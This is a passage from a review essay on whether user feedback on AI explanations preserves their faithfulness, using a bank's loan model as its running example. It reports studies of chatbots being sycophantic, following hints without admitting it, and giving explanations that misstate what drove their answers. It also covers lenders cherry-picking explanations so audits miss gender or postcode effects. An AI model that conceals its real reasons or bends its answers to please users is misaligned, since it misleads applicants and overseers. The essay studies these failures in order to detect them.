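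Greying out a word is safer than deleting it because readers can still see that the word had an influence. They may even realise from the greying that the classifier has relied on something odd. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a tension between selectivity and faithfulness. When faithfulness is critical, they suggest keeping the original explanation and adding highlights to it.

They describe other purposes for selection. Someone looking for faults in a model needs to see the most surprising influences, and a rejected applicant may want to see the ones she can change. If a loan officer says that postcode should not affect lending, software that selects for relevance would grey it out, but software that selects for surprise would highlight it, which helps the officer find out whether the model has a problem.

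### Choosing among valid arguments

Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, ask users what they understand rather than what they prefer. Their method uses justification logic, which explicitly records what supports each belief. An explanation is a chain or tree of statements that leads from assumptions to a conclusion. The software may offer an explanation only if it can justify every assumption and step.

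In the paper's example, a chatbot tells a sick user to drink more water because sickness causes fluid loss. The user marks each statement with a 1 if he can justify it and a 0 if he cannot. He accepts that he is sick but does not see why this leads to fluid loss. The chatbot can explain that step or find another argument for the advice. It chooses the explanation with the fewest parts it is unsure he can follow, and then the one with the fewest steps. It therefore tells him that being sick makes people thirsty, so he should drink more.

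Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation will end with an explanation the user understands, provided the software can give one. This is because the number of possible explanations is finite and truthful feedback never eliminates one that the user could follow. They leave for later work whether the user also accepts the explanation. For example, a police officer may understand that a driver was speeding to get to a party without accepting this as a reason.

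In a bank, this omission could make the software hide a true influence. Suppose the explanation is that the applicant lives in a high-risk postcode, which raised her score, so the bank refused her. The loan officer doesn't believe that the postcode raised the score and gives that statement a 0. The software treats the 0 as a failure to understand and rules out every explanation that uses the same step. Its later explanations will still be valid, but they may not mention the postcode.

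In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) learn from preferences among valid arguments. A step in a Sudoku explanation shows that certain known digits and rules force a particular digit into a cell. Software checks the step by assuming that the digit is wrong and looking for a contradiction. In one example, four known digits and three rules prove that a cell contains a 6. Eight known digits and one rule also prove it, and this second proof is longer but easier to follow.

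The software gives each component a cost and prefers the explanation with the lowest total. After each choice it updates the costs:

new cost = old cost + learning rate × (count in the rejected explanation − count in the chosen one)

If digits and rules both start with a cost of 1, the longer proof costs 9 and the shorter one 7. Suppose the user chooses the longer proof and the learning rate is 0.125. The cost of a digit falls to 0.5 and the cost of a rule rises to 1.25, so the longer proof now costs 5.25 and the shorter one 5.75.

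Foschini and colleagues noticed that an existing method often showed users pairs in which one explanation was at least as good as the other in every respect, so the user's choice gave the software little information. Their method, MACHOP, requires the second explanation to be better than the first in at least one respect. It also favours comparisons on properties that seemed to matter in earlier choices or that it has rarely tested. It produced better explanations than the existing method with simulated and real users.

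However, a valid argument for a conclusion faithfully explains how a system reached it only if the system used the same steps. The Sudoku proof shows why the cell must contain a 6, but the program may have found the digit by trial and error. Similarly, a chatbot could advise drinking water and give a sound argument that played no part in producing the advice.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | What users choose among | Guarantee | What could still be wrong |
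|---|---|---|---|
| PREF-XAI (Greco and colleagues) | Rules that match the prediction | No exceptions in the training data | The rule may fail on new cases or cite features the model does not use |
| Sufficient reasons for tree models (PyXAI) | Sets of feature values | The stated values always lead to the same prediction | The explanation may omit other influences |
| AlignXAI (Amare) | Outputs of four explanation methods | No other candidate is at least as good on every score and better on one | Fidelity has no minimum |
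| Selective explanations (Lai and colleagues) | Words in one LIME explanation | Greyed-out words remain visible | LIME may be wrong, and the highlighted words may not support the prediction |
| Justification logic (Luo and colleagues) | Arguments the software can justify | Every step is valid, on the assumption that the software's justified beliefs are true | The system may have reached its conclusion differently |
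| MACHOP (Foschini and colleagues) | Steps in solving a puzzle | The stated digits and rules prove the answer | The program may have found the answer differently |

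## Whether choosing among faithful explanations preserves fidelity

Let C be the set of candidate explanations, err(e) the error of explanation e measured against the bank's model, and τ the fidelity threshold, which is the highest error the bank allows. If err(e) ≤ τ for every e in C, the explanation the user chooses also has an error of at most τ, whatever the user's reasons for choosing it. The same holds in every later round if the model, the test and τ stay the same, so a loan officer could reject fifty explanations and accept the fifty-first, and its error would still be within the limit.

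This argument is valid, but it shows only that the error stays within the limit. If the first explanation had an error of 0.01 and the limit is 0.05, the officer's choices can make the error five times larger, which may be enough to change what she learns from the explanation. The bank's additive model gives postcode a weight of 0.40 and income 0.15. Making the two equal adds the least infidelity when each moves by half the gap, 0.125. With independent perturbations, this adds 0.125² + 0.125², or about 0.031. A limit of 0.05 therefore admits the explanation (0.25, 0.30, −0.05), which has an infidelity of 0.045 and puts income first. In general, two features whose weights differ by g can't swap order if the limit is below g² ÷ 2. A bank that cares about the order of the reasons needs a limit that strict, or a separate test of the ranking.

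The guarantee also depends on what the test measures, how precisely it does so, and which model it uses.

### True reasons that leave something out

Suppose a model refuses any loan applicant who has a low income or a listed postcode, and one applicant has both. One candidate explanation cites her income and the other cites her postcode. Each states a rule that the model applies without exception. The loan officer picks the income explanation, and the applicant concludes that a raise would get her the loan, but the model would still refuse her because of her postcode.

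| Income | Postcode | Model's decision | Decision the applicant expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Listed | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low | Not listed | Refuse | Refuse |
| Adequate | Listed | Refuse | Approve |
| Adequate | Not listed | Approve | Approve |

She learned from the explanation that the model refuses people with low incomes, and she assumed on her own that it approves everyone else. Her expectation is wrong only in the third row, but she will be in that row after a raise.

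Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that omitting detail, such as secondary factors, makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, "as long as what remains holds". They reject as misrepresentation any reason that the model's decision logic does not support. By this standard, "the model refuses applicants with low incomes" is faithful but incomplete.

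The defence fails if the letter says that the bank refused her because of her income and she reasonably takes this to be the only obstacle. Meske and colleagues themselves require that factors presented as decisive were decisive for the output. In this model, her low income was decisive in the sense that it was enough for a refusal, but not in the sense that changing it alone would have changed the decision. A person deciding what to do next needs to know whether a factor is decisive in the second sense.

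The defence also doesn't permit users to remove whatever they like. Meske and colleagues allow less omission as the stakes rise, and they let domain experts and the organisation using the system decide which factors must always appear. American law already partly settles this for lending by requiring lenders to give the principal reasons. Their distinction rests on a literature review and interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, so it is a proposal about how to judge explanations, not a finding about what readers infer from incomplete ones.

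One remedy is to test both the explanation and the conclusion a reader is likely to draw from it. Here, the applicant is likely to conclude that they would have got the loan with an adequate income. Running the model once with an adequate income would show that this is false, and the bank could then add that a higher income alone would not have been enough.

Another option is to set a minimum for completeness alongside the fidelity threshold. In the additive model, postcode and income together raise the applicant's score by 0.55. Income accounts for 27% of that and postcode for 73%, so a minimum of 80% would require the explanation to include both. For the model with the list of postcodes, Shapley values would give each factor half the credit, so the same minimum would again require both. Without such a rule, an officer could remove one factor per round from a long list, and every version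 would pass the fidelity test.

### Explanations that pass by luck

Software usually estimates an explanation's error from a sample of altered inputs, so the measured error differs from the true error. A user who chooses from a large set of candidates may be choosing among explanations that passed the fidelity check because of sampling error.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real system. Suppose there are 18 candidates, as many as AlignXAI generates for each decision. All have a true error of 0.12, so none should pass a threshold of 0.10. The measured errors include independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each candidate is one standard deviation above the threshold and passes with a probability of 0.16. The chance that at least one passes is

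1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁸ ≈ 0.96

The candidates that pass will have an average measured error of about 0.09, so they will look comfortably acceptable.

Repeated rounds make the problem worse if the software generates new candidates after each rejection. Suppose each candidate's true error is 0.14, two standard deviations above the threshold, so all of them should fail. Each has a 2.3% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 18 passes is 34%. After five rounds the software has tested 90 candidates, and the chance has risen to 87%. It approaches 100% if the officer keeps rejecting explanations.

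The software can guard against this by rescoring the chosen explanation on fresh samples before anyone uses it. In the example with a true error of 0.12, the new score has its own noise, so the explanation passes again with a probability of only 0.16. The chance that a bad explanation gets through falls from 0.96 to about 0.15. However, if the software rescores the next candidate after each failure, until one passes or none are left, the chance rises to 0.37.

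Using four times as many altered inputs in the second test halves the noise. This lowers the chance that any of the 18 candidates passes both tests to about 6%, even if the software tries them all. The larger sample adds little computation because only the explanations that passed the first test need it.

In real candidate sets, unlike this example, some candidates would normally have a true error below the threshold, although the officer has no particular reason to prefer them. Software also tends to score all the candidates on the same altered inputs, so their measured errors rise and fall together. In the extreme case where the noise is identical for all 18, the chance that any passes is 0.16 rather than 0.96. Rescoring on the same inputs would then achieve nothing, so the second sample must use new ones.

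### Thresholds that move

When a user rejects every candidate, the developer may be tempted to raise the permitted infidelity so that the software can offer others. The second lender's model weights missed payments, debts and low income at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while its officer believes the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose the candidates cover the whole range between these two sets of weights, the officer always asks for the explanation closest to her own belief, and the lender doubles the permitted infidelity after each rejection.

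| Rejections | Permitted infidelity | Officer's share | Missed payments | Debts | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 32% | 0.442 | 0.300 | 0.258 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 45% | 0.376 | 0.300 | 0.324 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.416 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 89% | 0.153 | 0.300 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |

After two rejections, the explanation ranks the three factors in the reverse of the model's order. After four, it repeats the officer's beliefs. She chose only from explanations that met the limit at the time, but the result is the same as if the software had edited the explanation to please her.

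A limit can also loosen without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a rule allows each new explanation to be at most 10% worse than the previous one. Infidelity could then rise from 0.05 to 0.50, the infidelity of the officer's own beliefs, in 25 rounds, though each step would look negligible. A rule that admits the best half of the candidates has a similar flaw, because a poor set of candidates lowers the standard.

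With a fixed threshold, the software must therefore be able to report that no remaining explanation is both acceptable to the officer and close enough to the model. It could then offer a different form of explanation, such as a counterfactual, or refer her objection to someone who can check the model.

### When explanation methods disagree

Candidate sets often combine the outputs of several explanation methods, which can explain the same decision very differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different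 methods were not comparable.

Krishna and colleagues developed measures for these concerns. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. If one explanation's top three are postcode, income and debts, and another's are income, postcode and debts, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 1/3.

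They applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, to several models. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into regions, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

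Applying the same fidelity test and threshold to all of these explanations can remove the worst of them. If the software instead scores each method on a test that suits that method, passing means something different for each explanation. Even with a common test, the explanations that pass can disagree about the main reason, as the two rankings of postcode and income did under a limit of 0.05.

People's preferences are a poor way to settle such disagreements. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 researchers and industry practitioners compared pairs of explanations of the neural network's predictions. When asked how they resolved disagreements, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do in 86% of their responses. They picked KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. If people who work with these methods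 choose by reputation, a loan officer who picks the explanation she finds most believable is unlikely to do better.

Software could instead show the officer that the methods give different results. A note that two methods rank postcode first and one ranks income first would at least warn her that it is uncertain which factor mattered most. Agreement would be less reassuring than it seems, because LIME and KernelSHAP both use altered copies of the input and could have the same error.

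### Cherry-picking

So far the officer has chosen in good faith, but a lender can use the same freedom to hide something. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who is refused a loan. Two counterfactuals are true: she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, or if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, which favours the one about gender, but it sends her the one about income and work. Both explanations would pass any fidelity threshold.

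Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a procedure the provider fixes in advance. The procedure specifies the models, the explanation methods, a utility function u that ranks the resulting explanations, and a rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1, meaning the procedure produced a better one by the provider's own standard.

The definition is hard to apply because a provider can choose the standard after seeing the explanations. In another of the paper's examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One counterfactual gives her €3,000 more income and makes her a man. A second gives her €1,000 more, a permanent job and one more year of age. The first changes two features and the second changes three, so the first is better by number of changes. But if the provider rescales the features and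 measures distance, the second, which doesn't mention gender, is closer (1.025 against 1.044). Distance is a respectable criterion, so an auditor who sees only the final choice has no reason to object.

Hinns and colleagues then simulated an audit using a model trained on the Adult dataset of census records. The provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features but secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code and could generate the same candidates. None of the provider's first 10 explanations changed more features than the best available candidate, but eight of the first 100 did. If that rate is typical, a random sample of 10 cases would miss the manipulation 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it.

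Detection is even harder if the auditor doesn't know the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine which counterfactuals a search finds. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 cases. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features than the unrestricted one, so chance variation in the search was large enough to hide the restriction.

These results raise a problem for adaptation to feedback, which also changes the ranking after someone has seen the candidates. If an officer keeps rejecting explanations that mention postcode, applicants get the same letters they would get from a lender that set out to conceal it. The officer gives the feedback, but the applicant needs the explanation and would gain from learning about the postcode. The bank might prefer that the applicant not know.

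Hinns and colleagues recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. For a bank, this would mean fixing the methods, seeds, threshold and mandatory reasons before the first round, and recording every candidate the officer rejects. An auditor could then see that she had turned down six explanations about postcode, but could not see candidates from runs that the bank never recorded.

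### Explanations of other models

The threshold argument requires every candidate to describe the same model. This is easy to overlook because developers often train many models with nearly equal accuracy, a situation known as the Rashomon effect. If L(f) is a model's average error on its task and f* is the best model found, the Rashomon set contains every model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Models in this set can rely on different features.

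Suppose the bank trains an alternative model with weights of 0.15 on postcode and 0.40 on income. Because the two features are correlated, it could predict defaults about as well as the model in use. The loan officer's swapped explanation has an infidelity of 0 when measured against the alternative model and 0.125 when measured against the model that refused the applicant. If the candidate set includes explanations of both models, each tested against its own model, the officer can choose an explanation that is perfectly faithful to a model that was not used in the decision.

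Similarly accurate models often receive different explanations. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to predict a car's actions from the objects around it. Feature rankings differed significantly both among 100 tree-based models whose performance was within 2% of one another and among 32 neural networks within 5% of the best. More data may reduce the problem. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) found that, on five public datasets, SHAP explanations of similarly accurate models varied widely with fewer than 128 training examples and gradually converged as the number grew.

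Models with different explanations don't always behave differently. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) call an explanation faithful if it reflects its own model's predictive behaviour. They trained 85 models on each of two tasks, predicting Californian house prices and the quality of red wine. They kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine, and explained each with SHAP and LIME. They then tested relations that should hold if an explanation is faithful, such as that changing the top-ranked feature alters the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. These tests don't require a known correct explanation.

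| Result | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature had no more effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Pairs of models with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |
| Such pairs whose behaviour did not differ accordingly | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |

When two models had different top features, their responses to changes in those features usually did not differ in the way the explanations implied. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences are often artefacts of the explanation method. They also warn that LIME's near-unanimous results could mean either that one feature really dominates or that LIME makes different models look alike. A failed check does not prove an explanation wrong, since features can interact. Still, developers have a reason to test each explanation against its model before treating a disagreement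 as a choice between two true accounts.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, July 2026) defines "faithful" differently, as close to the true relationships between features and outcomes in the data. By that definition, an explanation that accurately reported a lending model's bias would be unfaithful if the bias did not match who actually repays.

Li illustrates the Rashomon effect with 10,000 credit scores simulated from a simple formula with four inputs. Several types of model predicted the scores accurately, but their SHAP explanations differed. In the true formula, the use of available credit matters slightly more than past delinquencies (25 against 24). SHAP reversed this order for one neural network (22.6 against 25.4).

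Li's proposed system, RashomonLLM, uses a language model in three roles: to explain patterns in the data, to make predictions from that explanation, and to examine the errors and revise the instructions for writing explanations. The system repeats this process from 50 starting prompts by default, hiding a random 20% of the features in each iteration. It then splits the resulting explanations into separate claims and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations. On the simulated scores, its ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking, compared with 0.71 for SHAP. It was also 92.1% accurate at predicting which customers would leave a bank, compared with 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition.

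The theory behind the system assumes that a badly unfaithful explanation cannot lead to near-optimal predictions. Correlated features, such as income and postcode, can break this assumption. Li drew the four features in the simulated data independently, so the comparison with SHAP avoided this problem.

The combined explanation that majority rule produces also answers a different question from the applicant's. Suppose 30 of 50 explanations attribute defaults to low income and 20 to postcode. The system would keep income and drop postcode, even if the bank's model relied on postcode. Li treats each explanation as an account of the model that produced it, but presents the combined explanation as a claim about the wider population.

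*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% confused these two kinds of claim, treating explanations of a model as evidence about the data. In the paper's simulations, agreement among equally accurate models was a useful sign that an explanation had recovered the real relationships, especially the relative importance of features. A bank could use such agreement to judge whether low income really predicts default. But if the bank's own model disagrees with the others, the explanation they support is the wrong one to send to an applicant the bank has refused.

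## Language model explanations rewritten in conversation

When the loan officer complains about a surrogate or a feature attribution, her complaint goes to software that is separate from the model being explained. In a conversation with a language model, the same model produces the answer, the explanation and every revision. Her objection becomes part of the model's input for its next message, so it can change the answer as well as the explanation.

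### What an objection changes

Suppose the bank now uses a chatbot that reads each application, recommends a decision and explains it. It recommends refusing an applicant and explains that many people in her postcode default. The bank's tests confirm that the postcode determined the recommendation. The officer replies that an address is no reason to refuse anyone. The chatbot's next message can describe the first recommendation, the latest one, both or neither.

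| After the objection | As an account of the first recommendation | As an account of the latest recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Still refuse, but now because of income | Unfaithful | Unfaithful unless income now decides the matter |
| Approve, with the same remarks about postcode | As faithful as before | Unfaithful, because it leaves out what changed the recommendation |
| Approve, because her income is high enough | Does not apply | Unfaithful if the objection caused the change and the explanation omits it |
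| Still refuse, because of postcode | As faithful as before | Probably faithful, but the chatbot may just be repeating itself |

In the first row, the objection came after the chatbot's first recommendation, so it cannot have changed the reason for that recommendation. The chatbot then recommended refusal again, with its first recommendation in the input, and may have copied it. The bank can check by replaying the conversation with a higher income in the application. If the chatbot still recommends refusal, income did not decide the second recommendation either.

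The unfaithful explanation in the third row is the hardest to spot because it fits the new recommendation. A reader would conclude that the chatbot approves people with this income, but in a new conversation it would refuse the same applicant. A faithful explanation would be that the chatbot changed its recommendation after the officer objected, without finding anything new in the application.

A single comparison of the messages before and after an objection is weak evidence that the objection caused any difference between them. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs, and that small changes in punctuation can alter its output. The bank could replay the conversation 20 times with the objection and 20 times with a neutral request to look again. If the chatbot recommended approval 16 times after the objection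 and twice after the neutral request, the objection would account for most of the change.

### Influences that explanations leave out

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user over the evidence. As Herrewijnen and colleagues note, it also makes self-explanations more plausible.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether models mention influences on their answers in their step-by-step reasoning. The study ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, and most trials included a hint that pointed to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question. One experiment compared seven types of hint. The user-pleasing type stated that a user who is usually correct believes a particular answer. Models chose that answer in 45.5% of trials, the highest rate for any type, and mentioned the hint in 43.6%.

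Both figures are shares of all trials with that hint, so we cannot calculate from them how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it. Across 110 trials, models followed the hint in 50 and acknowledged it in 48. The number of silent cases could be as low as two, if all 48 acknowledgements came from trials in which the model followed the hint, or as high as 50, if none did. Models mentioned three other types of hint less often, although Mehta's abstract describes these hints as the least reported.

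An explanation that omits a hint is unfaithful only if the hint affected the answer. In the main experiment, models with ordinary instructions mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, but in many of the others they had ignored it and answered correctly. Across all instructions, 2,101 of the answers that did not mention the hint were correct, while 382 followed it.

When Mehta asked models afterwards whether they had noticed the hint, they said yes in 99.4% of trials with ordinary instructions. Mehta takes this as evidence that they deliberately omitted it, but concedes that the question may have prompted the answer. In another experiment, models told to look for hints apparently reported them in 68.2% of questions that contained none. That figure is uncertain, because the automatic count searched for words such as "hint" and could have included statements that there were no hints. So if the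 loan officer asks the chatbot whether her objection influenced it, a yes is weak evidence that it did.

Requiring the chatbot to discuss a user's objection could also give the objection more influence. When Mehta instructed models to report hints, they followed hints in 53.2% of trials, up from 29.5%, and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. The questions were not matched between conditions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the change.

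### When reasoning and answers change together

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, examined reasoning and answers separately. They gave five models questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical diagrams. They kept the questions each model answered correctly, then added a user's claim that a wrong answer was right. The claim came either with the question or after the model had answered. A panel of three language models judged whether the reasoning and the answer had shifted towards the claim.

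The table gives the average of the five models' percentages.

| Outcome | Claim with the question | Claim in a second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning did not shift, and the answer stayed correct | 57.9% | 62.1% |
| Reasoning shifted, and the answer matched the user's | 38.4% | 36.2% |
| Reasoning shifted, but the answer stayed correct | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning did not shift, but the answer matched the user's | 0.3% | 0.2% |
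| The answer was wrong in some other way | 2.1% | 0.8% |

When reasoning or answers shifted toward the user's claim, they mostly shifted together. The rates at which they shifted differed by an average of 1.39 percentage points when the claim came with the question and 0.77 points when it came in a second turn. Each conversation contained only one claim, so the study did not test whether the gap would keep shrinking over further rounds.

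A smaller gap between reasoning and answers can also accompany opposite changes in behaviour. The gap narrowed for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2, but only Grok became harder to mislead. In the second-turn setting, the share of cases in which both reasoning and answer gave way rose from 38.9% to 51.1% for Claude and fell from 36.3% to 10.7% for Grok.

When the user included the claim with the question, simply stating the wrong answer changed 57.9% of answers on average, while appealing to authority changed 45.1%. A loan officer who casually mentions what she thinks the reason is may therefore influence the chatbot as much as one who insists.

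Islam and colleagues call a model faithful when its reasoning and answer receive the same label. This requires only that the two be consistent. A chatbot that always adopted the user's view and then wrote an argument for it would always count as faithful, even if the argument never mentioned the user.

When a model's reasoning shifted on the clock questions, the shift first appeared in its description of the image in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, though human annotators and the judges agreed only modestly on where shifts began. A model that had read the clock correctly now described a different time in the same picture. If the model attributes the change to a closer look, its reasoning supports the new answer but gives the wrong cause for the change.

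Islam and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer. For questions on which a model had given in to all five forms of pressure they used, they replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. They left the user's claim in place and let the model write only the answer. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases on the mathematical problems but only 31.4% on the pathology slides.

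On the mathematical problems, changing the reasoning usually changed the answer, so the reasoning helped to cause it. But the user's claim had already altered the reasoning, which shows that an explanation can help to cause an answer without revealing what caused the explanation. On the pathology slides, most answers stayed wrong even when the reasoning supported the correct one, so the model must often have relied on something else, such as the user's claim.

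### Objections that contain evidence

A model that never changed its answer would be a poor assistant, because users sometimes have information it lacks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that revising answers in response to new information is useful, and that factual sycophancy is a failure of this process in which the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

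Researchers added false claims to factual questions and varied the source of the claims. The four models they tested followed claims from apparently reliable sources more often than claims from the user. The models followed the user's claims about as often even when told that only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that they do not defer only to please the person reading it.

Models that resist users therefore tend to resist good sources too. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and that of a source described as reliable in 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy made both kinds of revision less common. If a bank told its chatbot to stand firm against loan officers, the chatbot might also ignore their legitimate corrections.

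If the officer writes that she has seen the applicant's proof of a repaid debt, the chatbot has a good reason to reconsider. An explanation that cites the proof can be faithful to the new recommendation, though not to the old one. If the officer insists that income must be the reason for the recommendation, she has given no evidence about the applicant or the chatbot.

Whether a revision is justified is separate from whether its explanation is faithful. A chatbot that changed its recommendation only because the officer insisted, and admitted this, would give a faithful explanation of a bad decision. The admission would at least give the officer reason to distrust the new recommendation.

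### Rewriting for a particular reader

One way to stop objections from changing the answer is to fix the answer and change only the wording. Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this for fact-checking in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*. They trained PERPL, a small language model, with preference optimisation on choices made by simulated readers. PERPL takes a claim, a verdict, the evidence, an existing explanation and a profile of the reader, covering traits such as education, interests and a preference for careful or intuitive thinking, and rewrites the explanation once to suit that reader.

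In the evaluation, three language models checked whether each rewrite preserved the verdict, made only claims the evidence supported and avoided overstatement. A rewrite passed if at least two approved it. The same three models then compared the rewrite with the original in the role of the reader. A preference for the rewrite counted only if it held in both orders of presentation. The test covered 271 claims, with ten reader profiles for each.

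| System | Passed the fidelity check | Preferred to the original (range across three evaluators) | Passed and preferred (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, the model PERPL started from | 74.0% | 66.6–70.3% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 82.9–85.9% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 78.2–97.0% | 85.1% |
| PERPL | 95.8% | 84.8–95.1% | 86.2% |

PERPL passed the fidelity check on 95.76% of its 2,710 rewrites, compared with 99.08% for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 115 failures for PERPL and 25 for Astra. In direct comparisons, the simulated readers preferred PERPL's version 64% of the time when they had a consistent preference. Readers can like rewrites that are often inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites beat the originals in more than four-fifths of comparisons, but about one in six failed the fidelity check.

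PERPL seems to adapt to the individual reader. When the evaluators compared its rewrite for the intended profile with one for another profile chosen at random, the intended version won 75% of the consistent comparisons. But no real people took part, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that simulated readers may not share real readers' preferences.

The fidelity check compares a rewrite with the verdict and the supplied facts, not with any model's computation. The verdicts came from existing fact-checking datasets, so the system did not have to explain how a model had reached them. A rewrite can replace the original reasons with others that the evidence supports. When generating training examples, Wen and colleagues allowed different versions to draw on different parts of the evidence.

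This would be a serious weakness in a bank. Suppose the chatbot refuses an applicant because of her postcode, and her file also shows a low income. A rewritten explanation that cites only her income would preserve the refusal and state a fact from the file, so it could pass the same check. The bank would have to compare the rewrite with measurements of what influenced the chatbot, and require the rewrite to keep every principal reason.

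Shorter versions can also lose qualifications. In one example, PERPL responded to the claim that plants can absorb all the carbon dioxide people emit. For a reader inclined to deliberate, it explained why the claim was false and added that the evidence did not quantify how much plants and oceans can absorb. For an intuitive reader, it wrote two short sentences that were accurate but omitted this caveat.

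PERPL rewrites an explanation only once, so its results do not cover repeated objections. If each round rewrote the previous version with an independent 4.24% chance of introducing an error, and errors were never removed, about 19% of explanations would contain an error after five rounds. If each round instead rewrote the original explanation, the chance of an error in the latest version would stay at 4.24%.

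### What the feedback measures

More rounds of feedback can improve faithfulness if the feedback contains information about the model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) compared two kinds of feedback, using four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of reasoning questions. Each model answered a question, explained its answer and then revised the explanation over three rounds while the answer stayed fixed.

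In free-form critique, the model commented on whether its explanation reflected its actual reasoning and what was missing. In important-word feedback, it received a list of the five input words that mattered most to its answer. One version based the list on the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it drew on each word when answering. Another used integrated gradients, and in a third the model named the words itself.

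The researchers measured unfaithfulness with the inserted-word test, as the share of changed answers whose explanation did not mention the inserted word.

| Feedback | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form critique | 54.81% | 50.64% | 48.57% | 47.58% |
| Important words named by the model | 54.81% | 39.01% | 37.47% | 37.23% |
| Important words from integrated gradients | 54.81% | 38.80% | 36.84% | 36.30% |
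| Important words from attention | 54.81% | 38.48% | 36.58% | 36.02% |

One round of feedback listing important words reduced unfaithfulness more than three rounds of free-form critique. With the attention-based list, 87% of the total improvement came in the first round. The model received the same list in every round, so later rounds gave it another chance to use the list but no new information. Free-form critique was also not much better than no feedback. When Wang and Atanasova instead sampled 20 explanations without feedback and picked the most typical one, the unfaithfulness rate was 49.74%.

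The number of rounds therefore mattered less than what the feedback measured, but the test favoured important-word feedback. An explanation passes if it mentions an inserted word that changed the answer. Such a word is likely to be on the list of important words, which the model was told to work into its explanation. Explanations also grew longer over the rounds, which gave them more chances to include the inserted word. Words the model named itself worked almost as well as measured ones, so some of the benefit may have come simply from asking for specific words. A different fidelity test would show how much of the improvement was real.

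A method called *FaithLM* (2024) puts a fidelity score directly into the feedback. It asks a language model to write the opposite of an explanation, adds this to the original question and measures how much support for the original answer falls:

fidelity = support for the answer − support for the answer when told the opposite of the explanation

Suppose a model answers that the positive poles of two magnets cannot pull each other closer, and explains that similar poles repel. If it changes its answer when told that similar poles attract, the explanation scores highly. In each round, the model writing the explanations receives the earlier attempts with their scores and tries to write one that scores higher.

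The research on sycophancy implies a weakness in this score. The opposite of an explanation is an unsupported claim, much like an objection, so a model that accepts almost any claim would make almost any explanation look faithful. If the bank's chatbot reduced its support for a refusal from 0.9 to 0.3 whenever someone contradicted it, explanations based on postcode and income would both score 0.6, even if only the postcode decided the refusal. To correct for this, the tester would need to subtract the effect of contradicting an irrelevant statement, such as one about the applicant's favourite colour.

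The bank can avoid this problem by editing the application instead of arguing with the chatbot. If the officer insists that income was the reason, software could submit copies of the application in new conversations, without her objection. It would raise the income in some copies, lower the postcode's default rate in others, and record how often the recommendation changes. The chatbot would then use these results to revise its explanation.

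## Training models on feedback about their explanations

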